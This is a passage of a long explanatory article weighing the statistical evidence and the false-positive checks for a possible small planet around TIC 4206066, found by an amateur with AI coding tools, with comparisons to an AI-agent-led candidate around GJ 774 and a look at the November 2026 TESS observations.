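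### The same dip in 2018, 2020 and 2025

Wright calls the newest measurements "unmistakable", which is a strong word for dips that probably dim the star by less than 0.05%. Rabtsevych found better evidence when he downloaded the star's measurements from 2020 and 2018 and saw dips at the same interval. He had picked the star using only the newest data, and noise that happens to form a pattern in one year is unlikely to form the same pattern in two others.

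In the one test that Wright describes, Rabtsevych gave Claude Code two of the three data sets and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. He tried all three combinations, and the predictions were right each time. PCWPlus reports that the AI predicted dips in data that Rabtsevych had hidden from it, probably in the same test.

A correct prediction is evidence that the dips are real because noise would rarely produce one. The period is 3.18 days, or 76.3 hours, so a two-hour dip takes up 2.6 percent of it. If the dips in the third data set were noise, they could fall anywhere in the period, and the chance of their landing within an hour of the predicted time would be about 1 in 38. If Rabtsevych counted any overlap between the predicted and observed dips as a success, the chance would be about 1 in 19.

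The three predictions aren't independent, so their 1-in-38 odds can't be multiplied to give 1 in 55,000. Each prediction needs an ephemeris, which consists of the period and the time of one dip. The period has to be extremely accurate. An object with a 3.18-day period completes about 570 orbits in five years, so a one-minute error in the period grows to more than nine hours. *Refining the Ephemeris of TOI-3726.01* (Gao 2025) describes a candidate whose transits drifted steadily further from their predicted times because TESS had measured the period from only 27 days of data.

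Two data sets taken years apart give a much more precise period than one does, because a program can adjust the period until the dips in both line up. That adjustment makes the two agree whether or not the dips are real, so only the third data set tests whether they are. If the 2018 and 2020 data gave a prediction for 2025 that was off by an hour, the prediction for 2020 from the other two data sets would be off by only 17 minutes, and the one for 2018 by 24 minutes. If the prediction for 2025 succeeds, the other two almost certainly will too, which makes the chance of all three succeeding by coincidence about 1 in 38.

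The test also used no new data. Rabtsevych had already seen the dips in all three data sets when he ran it, and if they hadn't lined up, he would presumably have dropped the star. Hiding one data set from Claude Code didn't fix this, because he had kept the star on his list partly because of that data. The test was still worth running, since a wrong prediction would have exposed a mistake in the period or the code. He had to wait until November 2026 for new data.

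The more clearly the dips show up in the older data, the more those data add to the evidence. Once the ephemeris fixes when the dips should occur, only those times need checking, so even a fairly weak dip can be convincing. Normally distributed noise exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 at one chosen time only about once in 30,000 tries. For example, a standard vetting program can't detect the dip from Tripp's candidate around GJ 774 in the 2026 data alone, but at the times predicted from earlier data the star dims by 304 ppm on average, more than in any of 100,000 versions with shifted timing. A similar result for TIC 4206066 in 2018 and 2020 would make noise a very unlikely explanation, but the news accounts don't give the depth of its dips in either year.

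### How many false alarms would a search this large produce?

Among the roughly 300 billion combinations of star, period and starting time in a search of 126,000 stars, the number that look good by chance depends on the threshold and on how well the program estimates the noise:

| Signal-to-noise threshold | Chance hits if the noise estimate is right | Chance hits if the real noise is 20 percent larger |
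|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90,000 | 4.9 million |
| 6 | 310 | 90,000 |
| 7.1 | 0.2 | 500 |

A modest error in the noise estimate can make an otherwise safe threshold let through hundreds of false alarms, even after allowing for near-duplicates.

A real search gives a more practical estimate. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Dallas, Mullally and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for dips in the TESS light curves of stars that Kepler, an earlier and more sensitive space telescope, had also observed. The team treated any dip in a star's TESS data as a false alarm if Kepler had found nothing around that star. The search found 380,497 signals in 311,381 light curves of such stars. A cut on depth and six automated tests removed all but 159.

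At the same rate, 126,000 light curves would leave about 64 false alarms that had passed every test. If each had a 1-in-38 chance of lining up with the deepest dips in two older data sets, one or two would. So a competent search of this size could, by luck, produce a star with matching dips in three data sets if matching times were the only requirement. If the older dips also had to have the right depth and stand out clearly from the noise, the expected number of such stars would fall far below one.

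This estimate may well be too low for dips as shallow as those of TIC 4206066. Dallas and colleagues discarded any dip less than 1.3 times as deep as the noise in a single measurement. They would have discarded a 200-ppm dip in a light curve with 480 ppm of noise, because it is only 0.4 times as deep as the noise. A search for planets with such shallow dips has to keep much weaker signals, so it lets in more false alarms. But sector 98 lasted twice as long as an ordinary sector, which makes it easier to distinguish a real repeating dip from a fluke.

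### Noise that lasts for hours

Noise estimates are often too low because errors in neighbouring measurements aren't independent. If stray light makes a star look slightly too faint for two hours, it affects every measurement in those two hours, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Astronomers call this correlated noise, or red noise. The noise left in the average of *n* measurements is then roughly:

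remaining noise = √(noise of one measurement² / *n* + shared error²)

With 36 measurements and 480 ppm of noise in each, the first part comes to 80 ppm. A shared error of 50 ppm raises the total by 18 percent to 94 ppm, which is nearly the error in the table's last column.

Real errors can be larger than the scatter of individual measurements suggests. For the 2026 data on GJ 774, Tripp calculated an uncertainty of 43 ppm from that scatter, but the shifted versions of the data varied by 58 ppm, 35 percent more. In the noisiest sector, the actual variation was more than twice the calculated uncertainty.

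Several things cause such errors in TESS data. Scattered light from Earth and the Moon can change over a few hours, about as long as a transit. Temperature changes can affect the cameras' focus. When the telescope wobbles, each star shifts slightly on the detector, and its measured brightness changes because the pixels aren't all equally sensitive. The stars themselves also vary in brightness because of spots and churning hot gas at their surfaces.

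An instrument fault that repeats on a schedule can look like a planet, but the telescope's schedule doesn't match the 3.18-day dips very well. TESS orbits Earth about every 13.7 days, or 4.3 dip periods. In sector 98 it shed momentum from the wheels that steer it about every seven days, or 2.2 dip periods. Neither interval is a whole number of dip periods, so faults tied to either cycle would soon fall out of step with the dips, and would be even less likely to stay in step from 2018 to 2025.

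If the telescope causes a dip, other stars nearby on the detector should dim at the same time. Tripp examined 120 neighbours of GJ 774 and found no such dimming on average, and also checked that the telescope hadn't shed momentum during any of the transits. The public images of TIC 4206066 include its neighbours, so anyone can look for the same dimming there.

### What do 74 tests add?

Wright reports that Rabtsevych ran 74 tests on the 3.18-day dip but doesn't say how many it passed. Passing all of them would be less impressive than it sounds. If each test wrongly rejects 5 percent of real dips and the tests are independent, a real planet would fail three or four on average and have only about a 2 percent chance of passing them all. If the dip did pass all 74, the tests were probably either very easy to pass or measuring much the same thing.

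Passing a test is useful evidence only if real dips pass it more often than false alarms do:

new odds that the dip is real = old odds × (share of real dips that pass / share of false alarms that pass)

If every real dip passes a test and one in five false alarms does, a pass multiplies the odds that a dip is real by 5. But if every real dip also passes a second test, and so do 95 percent of the false alarms that passed the first, the second pass multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

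Tests of the same light curve overlap a lot in practice, even when they measure different features, as the six that Dallas and colleagues used do. One compares the mean depth of the individual dips with the median depth, because a single very deep dip can make it seem that there is a series. Another measures whether the dips are consistent with one another, and a third checks whether the folded light curve contains brightenings as strong as the dip. After the cut on depth, 72,886 signals from the stars without Kepler candidates remained. If the six tests were independent, multiplying their pass rates would give about 13 signals that pass them all, but 159 did, twelve times as many.

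The 74 tests probably overlap at least as much. Someone who asks an AI agent for dozens of tests of one star will probably get many variations on a few ideas, such as cleaning the light curve with a different window, grouping the measurements into wider bins or dropping a few days of data. These are good ways to catch programming mistakes and fragile results. But if random noise produced the dip, the dip will still appear in most of the tests, because they use nearly the same measurements.

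A failed test wouldn't have proved that the dips weren't real either, because the depth cut and six tests that removed nearly all the false alarms also removed 28 percent of the signals that Dallas and colleagues had matched to known Kepler signals.

### Stronger checks

A better way to measure the risk of a false alarm is to run the same search on data that can't contain the planet's repeating dips. Tripp removed the transits from the light curve of GJ 774, shifted the remaining data in each sector by a random amount and reversed some of the sectors in time. This scrambling preserves most of the noise, including errors that last for hours, but destroys any pattern that repeats from sector to sector. The highest signal-to-noise ratio the search found was 13.4 in the real light curve and 11.85 in 100 scrambled versions.

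A standard threshold can be misleading: noise alone produced a value of 11.85 in the scrambled versions, well above the usual 7.1, although the two numbers come from different search programs and aren't exactly comparable. The number of scrambled versions also limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can establish. If none of *n* trials produces a false alarm, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which is 3 percent for 100 trials. That is reassuring if someone picked the star in advance, but less so if it was the best of hundreds.

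For this reason, Rabtsevych would learn more by scrambling all 126,000 light curves and repeating the whole search than by scrambling one. This would take about as much computing as the original search, and the number of fake candidates that survived would show how often his method goes wrong. But he changed the methods between rounds and made some of the choices himself, so he would first have to turn those choices into fixed rules. Turning the light curves upside down, so that brightenings become dips, would be simpler but imperfect, because stars and instruments don't brighten and dim in quite the same way. Tripp found that the upside-down versions gave systematically lower peaks and left them out of the calculation.

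Adding artificial transits to the real data tests whether the search would recover a real planet and measure it correctly. Tripp added transits as deep as the candidate's in 147 trials, and in 136 of them the added signal was stronger than any from the scrambled data. The real signal was stronger than 87 percent of the artificial ones, which suggests that noise happened to strengthen it a little. Noise probably strengthened the signal from TIC 4206066 too, because Rabtsevych chose it from a very large set of stars. If so, its true dips are somewhat shallower than the measured ones, and the possible planet is a little smaller than 1.4 times Earth's width.

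Another check is to measure the star's brightness again from the original images with different software. For Tripp's candidate, this reduced the average depth in the 2026 data from 304 to 213 ppm, and 14 of the 100,000 shifted versions now contained a dip at least that deep, which is still only a 0.014 percent chance. But the candidate was one of 379 signals that had survived the first cuts, and multiplying by 379 to account for this gives 5 percent. Tripp considers a factor of five more appropriate, because only five of the signals went on to closer inspection. Different software can expose a processing error, but it can't rule out a fluke in the starlight, because every version starts from the same images.

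Wright and PCWPlus don't mention scrambled data, artificial transits or a second brightness measurement. Some of the 74 tests may have used them, and if so, those tests would probably be the most valuable to publish.

### The 11.13-day signal

Rabtsevych considers this signal less convincing. Wright doesn't say whether it appears in all three data sets, or whether any of the 74 tests were about it. The successful predictions were about the 3.18-day dip.

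The longer period would make a successful prediction stronger evidence. If the dip lasts about three hours, it fills only 1.1 percent of the period, so a dip caused by noise would fall within an hour and a half of the predicted time about once in 89 tries. But an ordinary sector contains only two or three dips to compare with the prediction.

Tripp left out one transit of GJ 774 in 2026 because a burst of scattered light had distorted it. Putting it back raised the average depth from 304 to 342 ppm, even though the average covered roughly twenty transits. In a group of two or three, a similar burst could produce most of the apparent dip or hide a real one.

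If Rabtsevych looked for the second signal only around TIC 4206066, he tested about 2.5 million combinations, far fewer than the 300 billion in the main search, which left fewer chances for noise to look like a signal. If he estimated the noise correctly, a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 would turn up by chance in only about one such search in 400. If the real noise were 20 percent larger than his estimate, it would turn up in about half of them. A ratio of 6 could therefore be good evidence or almost none, depending on how well he measured the noise.

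A simple test would be to leave out each 11.13-day dip in turn and see whether the others still produce a signal. If removing one dip makes the signal disappear, the evidence for a second planet depends on a few hours of data.

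## What besides a planet could cause the dips, and how would astronomers rule it out?

If the light that TESS records from TIC 4206066 really does dim every 3.18 days, the most serious alternative to a planet is a pair of eclipsing stars that happens to lie close to TIC 4206066 in the sky. Eclipsing pairs are common. A team of nearly 1,800 people led by the astronomer Veselin Kostov found almost 8,000 new ones in TESS data, according to Universe Today's *Citizen Scientists Help Discover 8,000 New Eclipsing Binaries*.

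### How a deep eclipse can look like a shallow dip

Each TESS pixel covers a square of sky about 21 arcseconds wide, roughly a ninetieth of the width of the full Moon. That is about 28 times the area a pixel covered on the Kepler telescope, as Collier, Giacalone and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation*, point out. Software usually adds up several pixels to measure one star, so the light of any neighbour in that patch ends up in the star's light curve. If the neighbour dims, the total drops too:

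observed dip = depth of the neighbour's eclipse × neighbour's share of the total light

A neighbour that supplies 0.1 percent of the light and loses 30 percent of its own during an eclipse causes a dip of 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or 300 ppm. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Event on the neighbour | Share of the light needed for a 300-ppm dip | How much fainter than the target |
|---|---|---|
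| Total eclipse (100%) | 0.03% | 8.8 magnitudes |
| Eclipse of one twin star by the other (50%) | 0.06% | 8.1 magnitudes |
| Partial eclipse (10%) | 0.3% | 6.3 magnitudes |
| Transit of a giant planet (1%) | 3% | 3.8 magnitudes |

(Five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.)

The dips of TIC 4206066 are probably 200 to 450 parts per million deep, and the star's magnitude is probably between 8 and 11, depending on its size. A neighbouring star that is totally eclipsed could therefore cause the dips even if it were as faint as magnitude 17 to 19.

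Away from the Milky Way, a square degree of sky contains very roughly 3,000 stars that faint, so a patch of four TESS pixels contains 0.4 on average. If 1 in 100 is an eclipsing binary, about 1 target in 250 has one in its patch. That's a small risk for a star picked at random, but among 126,000 stars it comes to about 500 contaminated light curves, and a search for repeating dips picks those out. Many of the 500 would have dips too deep or too shallow to pass for a small planet, but even one with dips of the right depth could cause a false detection.

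### Impostors that the two-hour dips argue against

A star orbiting TIC 4206066 could also cause the dips. Even the smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, so one that passed fully in front of TIC 4206066 would block at least 1 percent of its light. To block just 300 ppm, the companion would have to cross only the edge of the star's disc. At this orbital period, that eclipse would last 20 to 30 minutes. PCWPlus gives a duration of two hours, which rules out a grazing companion if the figure is even roughly right.

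Starspots are also a poor explanation for the dips. A spot stays in view for about half of the star's rotation, so on a star that turned once every 3.18 days it would dim the light for about 38 hours at a time. Spots also form and fade over weeks or months, so they wouldn't produce dips on the same schedule from 2018 to 2025.

The remaining alternatives all involve light from other stars. The dips could come from an unrelated binary far in the background, a faint eclipsing pair in a wide orbit around TIC 4206066, or a single star with a planet of its own.

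A hidden star can also make a real planet look smaller than it is. If TIC 4206066 were two equally bright stars too close together to tell apart, only half of the light would come from the one with the planet. The true transit would then be twice as deep as it looks. The planet's radius would be √2 times as large, or about 2 Earth radii instead of 1.4, and a planet that size probably isn't bare rock.

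### What the light curve can reveal

Two of the usual checks need only the TESS data. One compares the odd-numbered dips with the even-numbered ones. In a binary, each star passes in front of the other once per orbit, which makes two eclipses. If the eclipses are about equally deep, a search program reports them as a single repeating dip with half the true period. If that happened here, the 3.18-day signal would come from a binary with a 6.36-day orbit, and every other dip would be slightly deeper because two stars are rarely identical.

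The other check looks for a secondary eclipse, a shallower dip between the main ones. It catches binaries in which one star is much dimmer than the other. For these, the program finds the correct period, and every main dip is the dim star passing in front of the bright one. The secondary eclipse occurs when the dim star passes behind the bright one and its light is blocked. A planet's light is also blocked when it passes behind its star, but for a small planet the drop is usually far too slight for TESS to detect.

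Anyone can run these checks at home, and they rule out many signals. Collier and colleagues applied them to 584 signals that professionals had already put on the TESS project's official candidate list. The odd-even test removed 70 as likely eclipsing binaries, and the secondary-eclipse test removed another 18, for a total of about 15 percent.

Passing the odd-even and secondary-eclipse tests means less when the dips are shallow. Suppose a planet candidate has 17 transits, each 200 ppm deep with 80 ppm of noise. The average depth of the nine odd dips is uncertain by 27 ppm and that of the eight even dips by 28 ppm, so the difference between them is uncertain by 39 ppm. The odd dips would have to be nearly 120 ppm deeper than the even ones for the difference to reach three times its error. A secondary eclipse a tenth as deep as the main dip would be only 20 ppm deep, too shallow to detect with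 19 ppm of noise left after averaging.

Tripp had more data, from eight sectors, for the 365-ppm candidate at GJ 774. Its odd dips average 353 ppm deep and its even dips 359 ppm, each with an error of about 40 ppm, and any secondary eclipse is shallower than 40 ppm. The three data sets for TIC 4206066 are unlikely to give as good a result.

### Finding the star that dims

The TESS images show roughly where the dimming occurred. A program averages the images taken during the dips and subtracts the result from the average of images taken just before and after. Stars that didn't change cancel out, and the one that dimmed remains as a bright spot. If the spot lies a pixel or two away from the target, the dips come from another star.

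This method can locate the source to a fraction of a pixel when the signal is strong, but it can fail badly when the signal is weak. GJ 774's two stars are 17.6 arcseconds apart, or 0.85 of a pixel. The official software's positions for the four sectors had about 7 arcseconds of scatter on top of their stated errors, and Tripp concluded that these positions couldn't locate the source.

Astronomers can download a list of neighbouring stars in seconds from the Gaia telescope's catalogue. The catalogue lists stars down to about magnitude 21, which is faint enough to include nearly any separate star that could cause these dips. A program can then calculate how deep an eclipse each neighbour would need to cause them, and rule out any that would have to lose more than 100 percent of its light.

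Gaia can miss faint stars within a few arcseconds of a bright one because the glare hides them. To check for such stars behind the pair GJ 774, Tripp's paper uses old photographs. The pair moves across the sky by 0.86 arcseconds a year, so plates from 1979 to 1995 show its current position without the two stars in the way. A background star would have to be magnitude 17.8 or brighter to cause the dip, even if it were completely eclipsed. The plates would show stars as faint as magnitude 18.5, and there are none at that position.

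That trick probably works less well for TIC 4206066. A star 116 light-years away with a typical sideways speed of 30 km/s would move about 0.18 arcseconds a year, or 8 arcseconds in 45 years. A bright star's blurred image on an old plate can easily be that wide.

Astronomers usually look for close companions by taking a high-resolution image with a large telescope. Some telescopes use adaptive optics, in which a flexible mirror corrects the blur of the atmosphere many times a second. Others take speckle images. For example, the twin instruments Zorro and 'Alopeke on the 8-metre Gemini telescopes take thousands of 60-millisecond exposures, each so short that the blur barely changes, and software combines them. According to Collier and colleagues, these images reveal companions 5 to 8 magnitudes fainter than the star, within about an arcsecond of it.

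At TIC 4206066's distance, a tenth of an arcsecond corresponds to 3.6 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. An image of this kind could miss a companion much closer to the star than that, as well as the faintest stars that could cause the dips. But it would rule out most of the stars in the table above in the area that Gaia covers worst.

### Watching from the ground

Ground-based telescopes have much smaller pixels than TESS, so they can measure the target and its neighbours separately. An observer watches the field during a predicted dip and checks which star fades.

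Astronomers can often check whether a neighbouring star is fading more easily than they can detect the dip in the target. A 300-ppm dip is hard to measure through the atmosphere, but a neighbour that supplies 0.3 percent of the light would have to fade by 10 percent to cause the dip, which is a large change. If TIC 4206066 is magnitude 8, that neighbour would be magnitude 14.3, within reach of a good amateur telescope. If none of the neighbours fades, the dip must come from the target or from something very close to it.

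Astronomers sometimes detect the planet's own transit with ground-based telescopes. *Three short-period Earth-sized planets around M dwarfs discovered by TESS* (2024) reports that ground-based observations traced the transits to the target stars, so the team could exclude the other nearby stars from its calculations. The target stars are red dwarfs, which are small, so an Earth-sized planet causes a comparatively deep dip.

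Observing the dips in several colours also helps distinguish a planet from a pair of eclipsing stars. A planet is dark, so it blocks nearly the same fraction of the star's light at every colour. When two stars of different temperatures eclipse each other, the depth of the dip changes with the filter used.

### Measuring the wobble

The checks described so far work by ruling out other explanations. A more direct test is to measure the mass of the orbiting object. Astronomers usually do this by measuring the star's radial velocity, the speed at which it moves toward or away from Earth.

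A planet and its star orbit their common centre of mass, so their speeds are in inverse proportion to their masses:

star's speed = planet's speed × (planet's mass / star's mass)

If the star has 0.9 solar masses, a planet with a 3.18-day orbit circles it at a distance of 6.1 million km and a speed of 140 km/s. A planet of three Earth masses would be about 100,000 times lighter than the star, so it would make the star move at about 1.4 m/s, a walking pace. If the star has 0.6 solar masses, the same planet would move it at 1.8 m/s, so 1.5 m/s is a fair middle figure. A planet of the same width made half of water would have only 1.6 Earth masses and would move the star at less than 1 m/s.

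A stellar companion on the same orbit would move TIC 4206066 at 12 km/s or more, nearly ten thousand times faster than a planet would. Two ordinary spectra taken at the right times would be enough to rule one out. Tripp uses Gaia's radial velocities for the same test on GJ 774. Neither star's speed varies by more than 2 km/s, whereas a stellar companion on a 4.2-day orbit would make it vary by at least 17 km/s. This test can't rule out a faint binary in the background, because such a binary wouldn't move the bright star.

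Detecting a velocity shift of 1.5 m/s takes one of the best spectrographs in the world. HARPS in Chile reaches about 1 m/s, and ESPRESSO on the Very Large Telescope and MAROON-X in Hawaii do better. TIC 4206066 is probably close enough to the celestial equator for all three to observe it.

If each spectrum gives the star's speed with an error of *σ*, then *N* spectra spread around the orbit give the size of the wobble with an error of about *σ*√(2/*N*). Measuring a 1.5 m/s wobble to within 20% requires an error of 0.3 m/s, which takes about 22 spectra if the error per spectrum is 1 m/s and about 90 if it is 2 m/s.

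Which of those figures applies may well depend on how active the star is. Spots and churning gas distort a star's spectrum and can make it look as if the star is moving at several metres per second. So although spots are a poor explanation for the dips, they could make a planet harder to confirm. If the star is active, the measurement might not be possible even with ESPRESSO.

This method quickly reaches its limits with smaller planets, such as Tripp's candidate around GJ 774. If that candidate has the same composition as Earth, it moves its star at 0.27 m/s. Tripp's paper estimates that a marginal detection would take at least 100 ESPRESSO observations, even if the star's own activity added no noise.

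### The false-positive probability

When nobody can measure the mass, astronomers fall back on statistical validation. The most widely used program for TESS candidates is probably TRICERATOPS, a public package that Steven Giacalone, one of Collier's co-authors, wrote with Courtney Dressing. It works through a list of explanations: a planet of the target star, a star eclipsing the target, a planet or a binary hidden in its glare, and a planet or a binary at each known neighbour. For each of them it calculates:

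probability = (how common it is × how well it fits the dip) / (the same product, summed over all explanations)

The program estimates how common each explanation is from surveys of planets and binary stars and from a model of the background stars in that direction. It estimates how well each explanation fits by simulating it many times, with different orbits and sizes, and comparing the results with the light curve. Collier and colleagues ran the program 20 times per candidate, with a million simulated cases each time, because the answer varies a little from run to run.

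The false-positive probability is the combined probability of every explanation except a planet that orbits the target. The program also reports how much of that probability comes from known neighbouring stars. *Three short-period Earth-sized planets around M dwarfs discovered by TESS* gives the usual limits as less than 1 percent for the total and less than 0.1 percent for the neighbours. Tripp uses 1.5 percent for the total. The planet in *GJ 238 b* (2024), which is 0.57 times as wide as Earth, passes easily with 0.038 percent.

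Whether a candidate passes can depend on having a high-resolution image. Collier and colleagues calculated the probability with and without the image for every candidate that had one. Of the 68 planets that passed with an image, 72 percent would have failed without it, including all those smaller than 1.7 Earth radii. This is probably because even a very faint star can mimic a small planet's shallow dip, and faint stars are numerous and easy to overlook. The possible planet at TIC 4206066, at 1.4 Earth radii, is in this size range.

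Astronomers trust planet candidates more when a star has several, because two unrelated binaries are unlikely to lie behind the same star. They used this argument to validate 851 Kepler planets at once. The 11.13-day signal could strengthen the case for the 3.18-day one in the same way, but only if it is real, and it is currently the weaker of the two.

TRICERATOPS assumes that something in the sky caused the dip. The calculation doesn't include noise or a telescope fault as possible causes, so a dip caused by either can still get an excellent score. This limitation matters for amateurs working with AI agents.

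### A worked example: GJ 774

Tripp ran TRICERATOPS on the GJ 774 candidate, with the brighter star, GJ 774 A, as the target:

| Explanation | Probability | Counts as a false positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Planet of A | 0.526 | no |
| Planet of A, diluted by a background star | 0.164 | no |
| Planet of A, which has an unseen companion | 0.049 | no |
| Planet of GJ 774 B | 0.214 | yes |
| Planet of an unseen companion of A | 0.043 | yes |
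| Eclipsing binary in any arrangement | 0.005 | yes |

The last three rows add up to the false-positive probability of 0.26. Eclipsing binaries contribute only half a percent. Almost all of it comes from uncertainty about which star the planet orbits, which is why the candidate fails validation.

The false-positive probability also depends on how common small planets are assumed to be around each type of star. In Tripp's paper, varying the assumed rates by a factor of three in either direction gives probabilities from 0.08 to 0.55, all too high to pass the validation threshold.

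The dips could come from the other star, GJ 774 B. It is about a third as bright as A, so it would have to dim by about 1,090 ppm to cause a dip worth 365 ppm of A's light. Tripp's paper separates the light of the two stars with a model of how TESS blurs a point of light, and finds that B dims by 109 ppm, with an error of 115. This appears to favor A strongly, but in the 2026 data alone, about 40 percent of the missing light comes from B's position, and the paper has no explanation for it. The probability that A is the host ranges from 59 to 97 percent, depending on the assumptions.

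A ground-based telescope could show which star the dips come from, since it can easily separate the pair. According to the paper's rough estimate, if B is the host, a 1-metre telescope would detect B's dip at about three times the noise in a single transit, so a few nights would be enough. A also needs a high-resolution image, because the one archived under its name was taken with the telescope pointed at B.

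An AI agent called Hark worked all this out, including the mislabelled image. It chose the targets, ran the analysis and wrote the text. Tripp, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, describes the project as a test of whether an agent could carry out a planet search with very little human input. Tripp acknowledges not having independently checked the analysis. The best outside support is that the official TESS software had already found the same period, depth and duration. Including the argument about B's light in the calculation would have brought the probability down to 6 to 8 percent. The paper deserves credit for reporting that figure without treating it as validation.

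### Which checks has TIC 4206066 had?

Wright describes only one of the 74 tests, the prediction of dips in a hidden data set. That test helps rule out noise but not an eclipsing binary, which would also have passed it.

Neither Wright nor PCWPlus mentions a comparison of odd and even dips, a search for secondary eclipses, a check on the position of the missing light, or a list of neighbouring stars from Gaia. The 74 tests may well have included all four, because they are standard, they need only public data, and a coding agent asked to disprove a planet would probably suggest them early. Neither account reports a high-resolution image, ground-based photometry, radial velocities or a false-positive probability either. Anyone could calculate the false-positive probability at home, but a planet this small would probably fail that test without a high-resolution image.

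The remaining checks require new telescope observations, unless suitable data are already in the archives. Planet hunters have monitored many nearby stars for decades, and someone may already have taken spectra of this one for another purpose. Even a few old spectra could rule out a stellar companion.

The astronomer Kevin Hardegree-Ullman told Wright that ruling out false positives is the biggest challenge in confirming planets. He named three difficulties: the faintness of the stars, the number of candidates, and the competition for telescopes. Faintness should be the smallest problem for TIC 4206066, because the star is close and fairly bright, but the other two apply in full. Collier and colleagues report that NASA has more than 7,000 candidates. Taking 50 half-hour spectra of each would require 175,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of clear nights on one telescope. An amateur's candidate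 has to compete for telescope time with thousands that professional teams have already vetted. Publishing the results of odd-even, secondary-eclipse and image-position tests would be the easiest way to improve its chances.

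## What did the November 2026 observations test, and what have they shown?

The observations tested whether TIC 4206066 dims at times that Rabtsevych had published more than three weeks before observing began. As of December 5, 2026, no one appears to have published a result, and the data may not be out yet. According to NASA's *Observing dates*, the data from each sector must be in the public archive within two months of the sector's end. This sector was scheduled to end on November 26, so the deadline is January 26, 2027. MIT often releases roughly processed images sooner, so an answer could come before then.

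### How Rabtsevych got the observations

He applied through the Director's Discretionary Targets programme, which sets aside up to 500 two-minute slots in each sector for stars that other TESS programmes don't cover. An applicant emails MIT two completed templates, one for the proposal and one for the list of stars. The mission's principal investigator then reviews the request with the team that operates the telescope and a science expert whom the investigator picks. They also check that the star will fall on one of the camera's detectors.

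MIT normally wants proposals six weeks before a sector begins, which meant September 19. Rabtsevych probably missed that date, because he used Jev, which came out on September 14, and his search and tests took about two weeks. But MIT accepts some proposals up to two weeks before the start, and he was well within that limit.

Approval doesn't mean the reviewers think the planet exists. MIT's description of the process doesn't mention any test a planet candidate must pass, and there was little competition for the slots. MIT's list shows eight active two-minute programmes, his and seven later ones, covering nine stars in total. Even if all nine were in the same sector, they would fill less than 2 percent of the slots. The TESS Users Committee (2026), a panel that advises the project, notes that the discretionary programme regularly gets fewer requests than it has room for.

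His request is number 100 on the list, under the spelling Pavel Rabtsevich, and the star is described there as "a nearby K-dwarf". K dwarfs are orange stars, smaller and cooler than the Sun, and most are about 0.6 to 0.85 times its width. A radius of 0.91 times the Sun's is therefore unlikely. The star could still have the radius that best fits Rabtsevych's temperature for it, 0.61 times the Sun's, or be only "a little smaller" than the Sun.

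### What the two-minute measurements add

TESS didn't have to change its survey to observe the star, although Wright says that Rabtsevych asked for the telescope to be "positioned" to do so. MIT's *Observation Sector 110* describes the sector as the twelfth of sixteen covering the southern sky. Changing the survey for a single object is a much bigger request. TESS did so for the comet 3I/ATLAS, and the TESS Users Committee wants any further change of this kind to require strong justification.

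According to NASA's *Basic Instructions* for observing proposals, TESS saves an image of its whole field of view every 200 seconds, and small cutouts around selected stars every 20 seconds or two minutes. TIC 4206066 would therefore have been in the data anyway, but Rabtsevych's request put it on the list for two-minute cutouts.

Measuring every two minutes instead of every 200 seconds hardly helps to detect a two-hour dip. The dip contains 60 measurements instead of 36, but the telescope collects the same total amount of light. If one 200-second measurement has 480 ppm of noise, a two-minute one has about 620 ppm, and the average over the dip has 80 ppm in both cases.

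Two-minute data show the edges of a dip in more detail. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would take only two or three minutes to move fully onto the star's disc if it crossed near the middle. But these dips are so shallow that noise would probably hide most of that detail.

The bigger benefit may come from the official TESS software, which, according to Tripp, periodically searches the two-minute data and produces a report on each signal it finds. If it finds the 3.18-day dip, the original detection will have been checked by software that neither Rabtsevych nor his AI tools wrote.

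### The predictions he published

Rabtsevych posted the predicted times on Zenodo, a public repository, in the week of October 5. Zenodo dates every upload and keeps earlier versions, so outsiders can check that the predictions came before the observations.

Nobody had seen the November data in early October, so he couldn't have chosen this star, the period or the search method based on how well they worked on those data. His earlier prediction test with Claude Code couldn't offer the same assurance, because it used data he had already seen.

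However, he could still choose how to analyse the new data after seeing them. That choice matters because switching software reduced the average depth of Tripp's candidate by 30 percent. A strict prediction would therefore give the times and their errors, the expected depth, the method for cleaning the light curve and the result that would count as a failure.

Wright mentions only the times. In his post on X, Rabtsevych's standard was whether the star dims "on time". Without a stated margin, a dip three hours late could count as a near hit or a miss.

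The margin strongly affects how often noise could pass the test. At a single chosen time, noise produces an average dip of at least three times its error about once in 740 tries. But the 3.18-day period contains about 150 half-hour steps, so if he accepted a dip that strong at any point in the period, noise would produce one almost 20% of the time.

### How accurately can he predict a transit?

A prediction needs the time of one transit and the period:

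predicted time = time of a known transit + (orbits since then × period)

The period is the time between two widely separated transits divided by the number of orbits between them. TESS probably first observed the star in late 2018, since it returns to each part of the sky at about the same season. From then until the middle of TESS's sector 98, in early December 2025, an object with a 3.18-day period would have completed about 800 orbits. An error of 20 minutes in the time between the two transits would therefore change the calculated period by only 1.5 seconds.

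November 2026 was only about 107 orbits after the middle of sector 98. Because 107 is 0.13 times 800, the error in the prediction is roughly:

prediction error = √((1.13 × error in the 2025 time)² + (0.13 × error in the 2018 time)²)

If the 2025 time is accurate to 10 minutes and the 2018 time to 20, the prediction is accurate to about 12 minutes. Even if both times are off by half an hour, the prediction is off by only about 34 minutes. That is much shorter than the two-hour dip, but observing only during the predicted two hours would then miss more than a quarter of it.

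The calculation only works if the orbit count is right. Roughly 570 orbits separate the 2020 and 2025 data, and a count that was off by one would change the period by 8 minutes. That error would make the prediction wrong by about 14 hours by November 2026.

Sector 98 is long enough to prevent that mistake. If it contains 17 transits and each is timed to within half an hour, they give the period to within about 1.5 minutes without any older data, which is accurate enough to tell which count is right. The 2018 data are another check, because a wrong count would put the 2018 dips more than a day from where they should be.

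For comparison, Tripp gives the period of the GJ 774 candidate with an error of 0.000010 days, or less than a second. That error would shift a prediction 107 orbits ahead by only a minute and a half. If the dips of TIC 4206066 are real and Rabtsevych measured them with even modest care, they should occur close to the times he posted.

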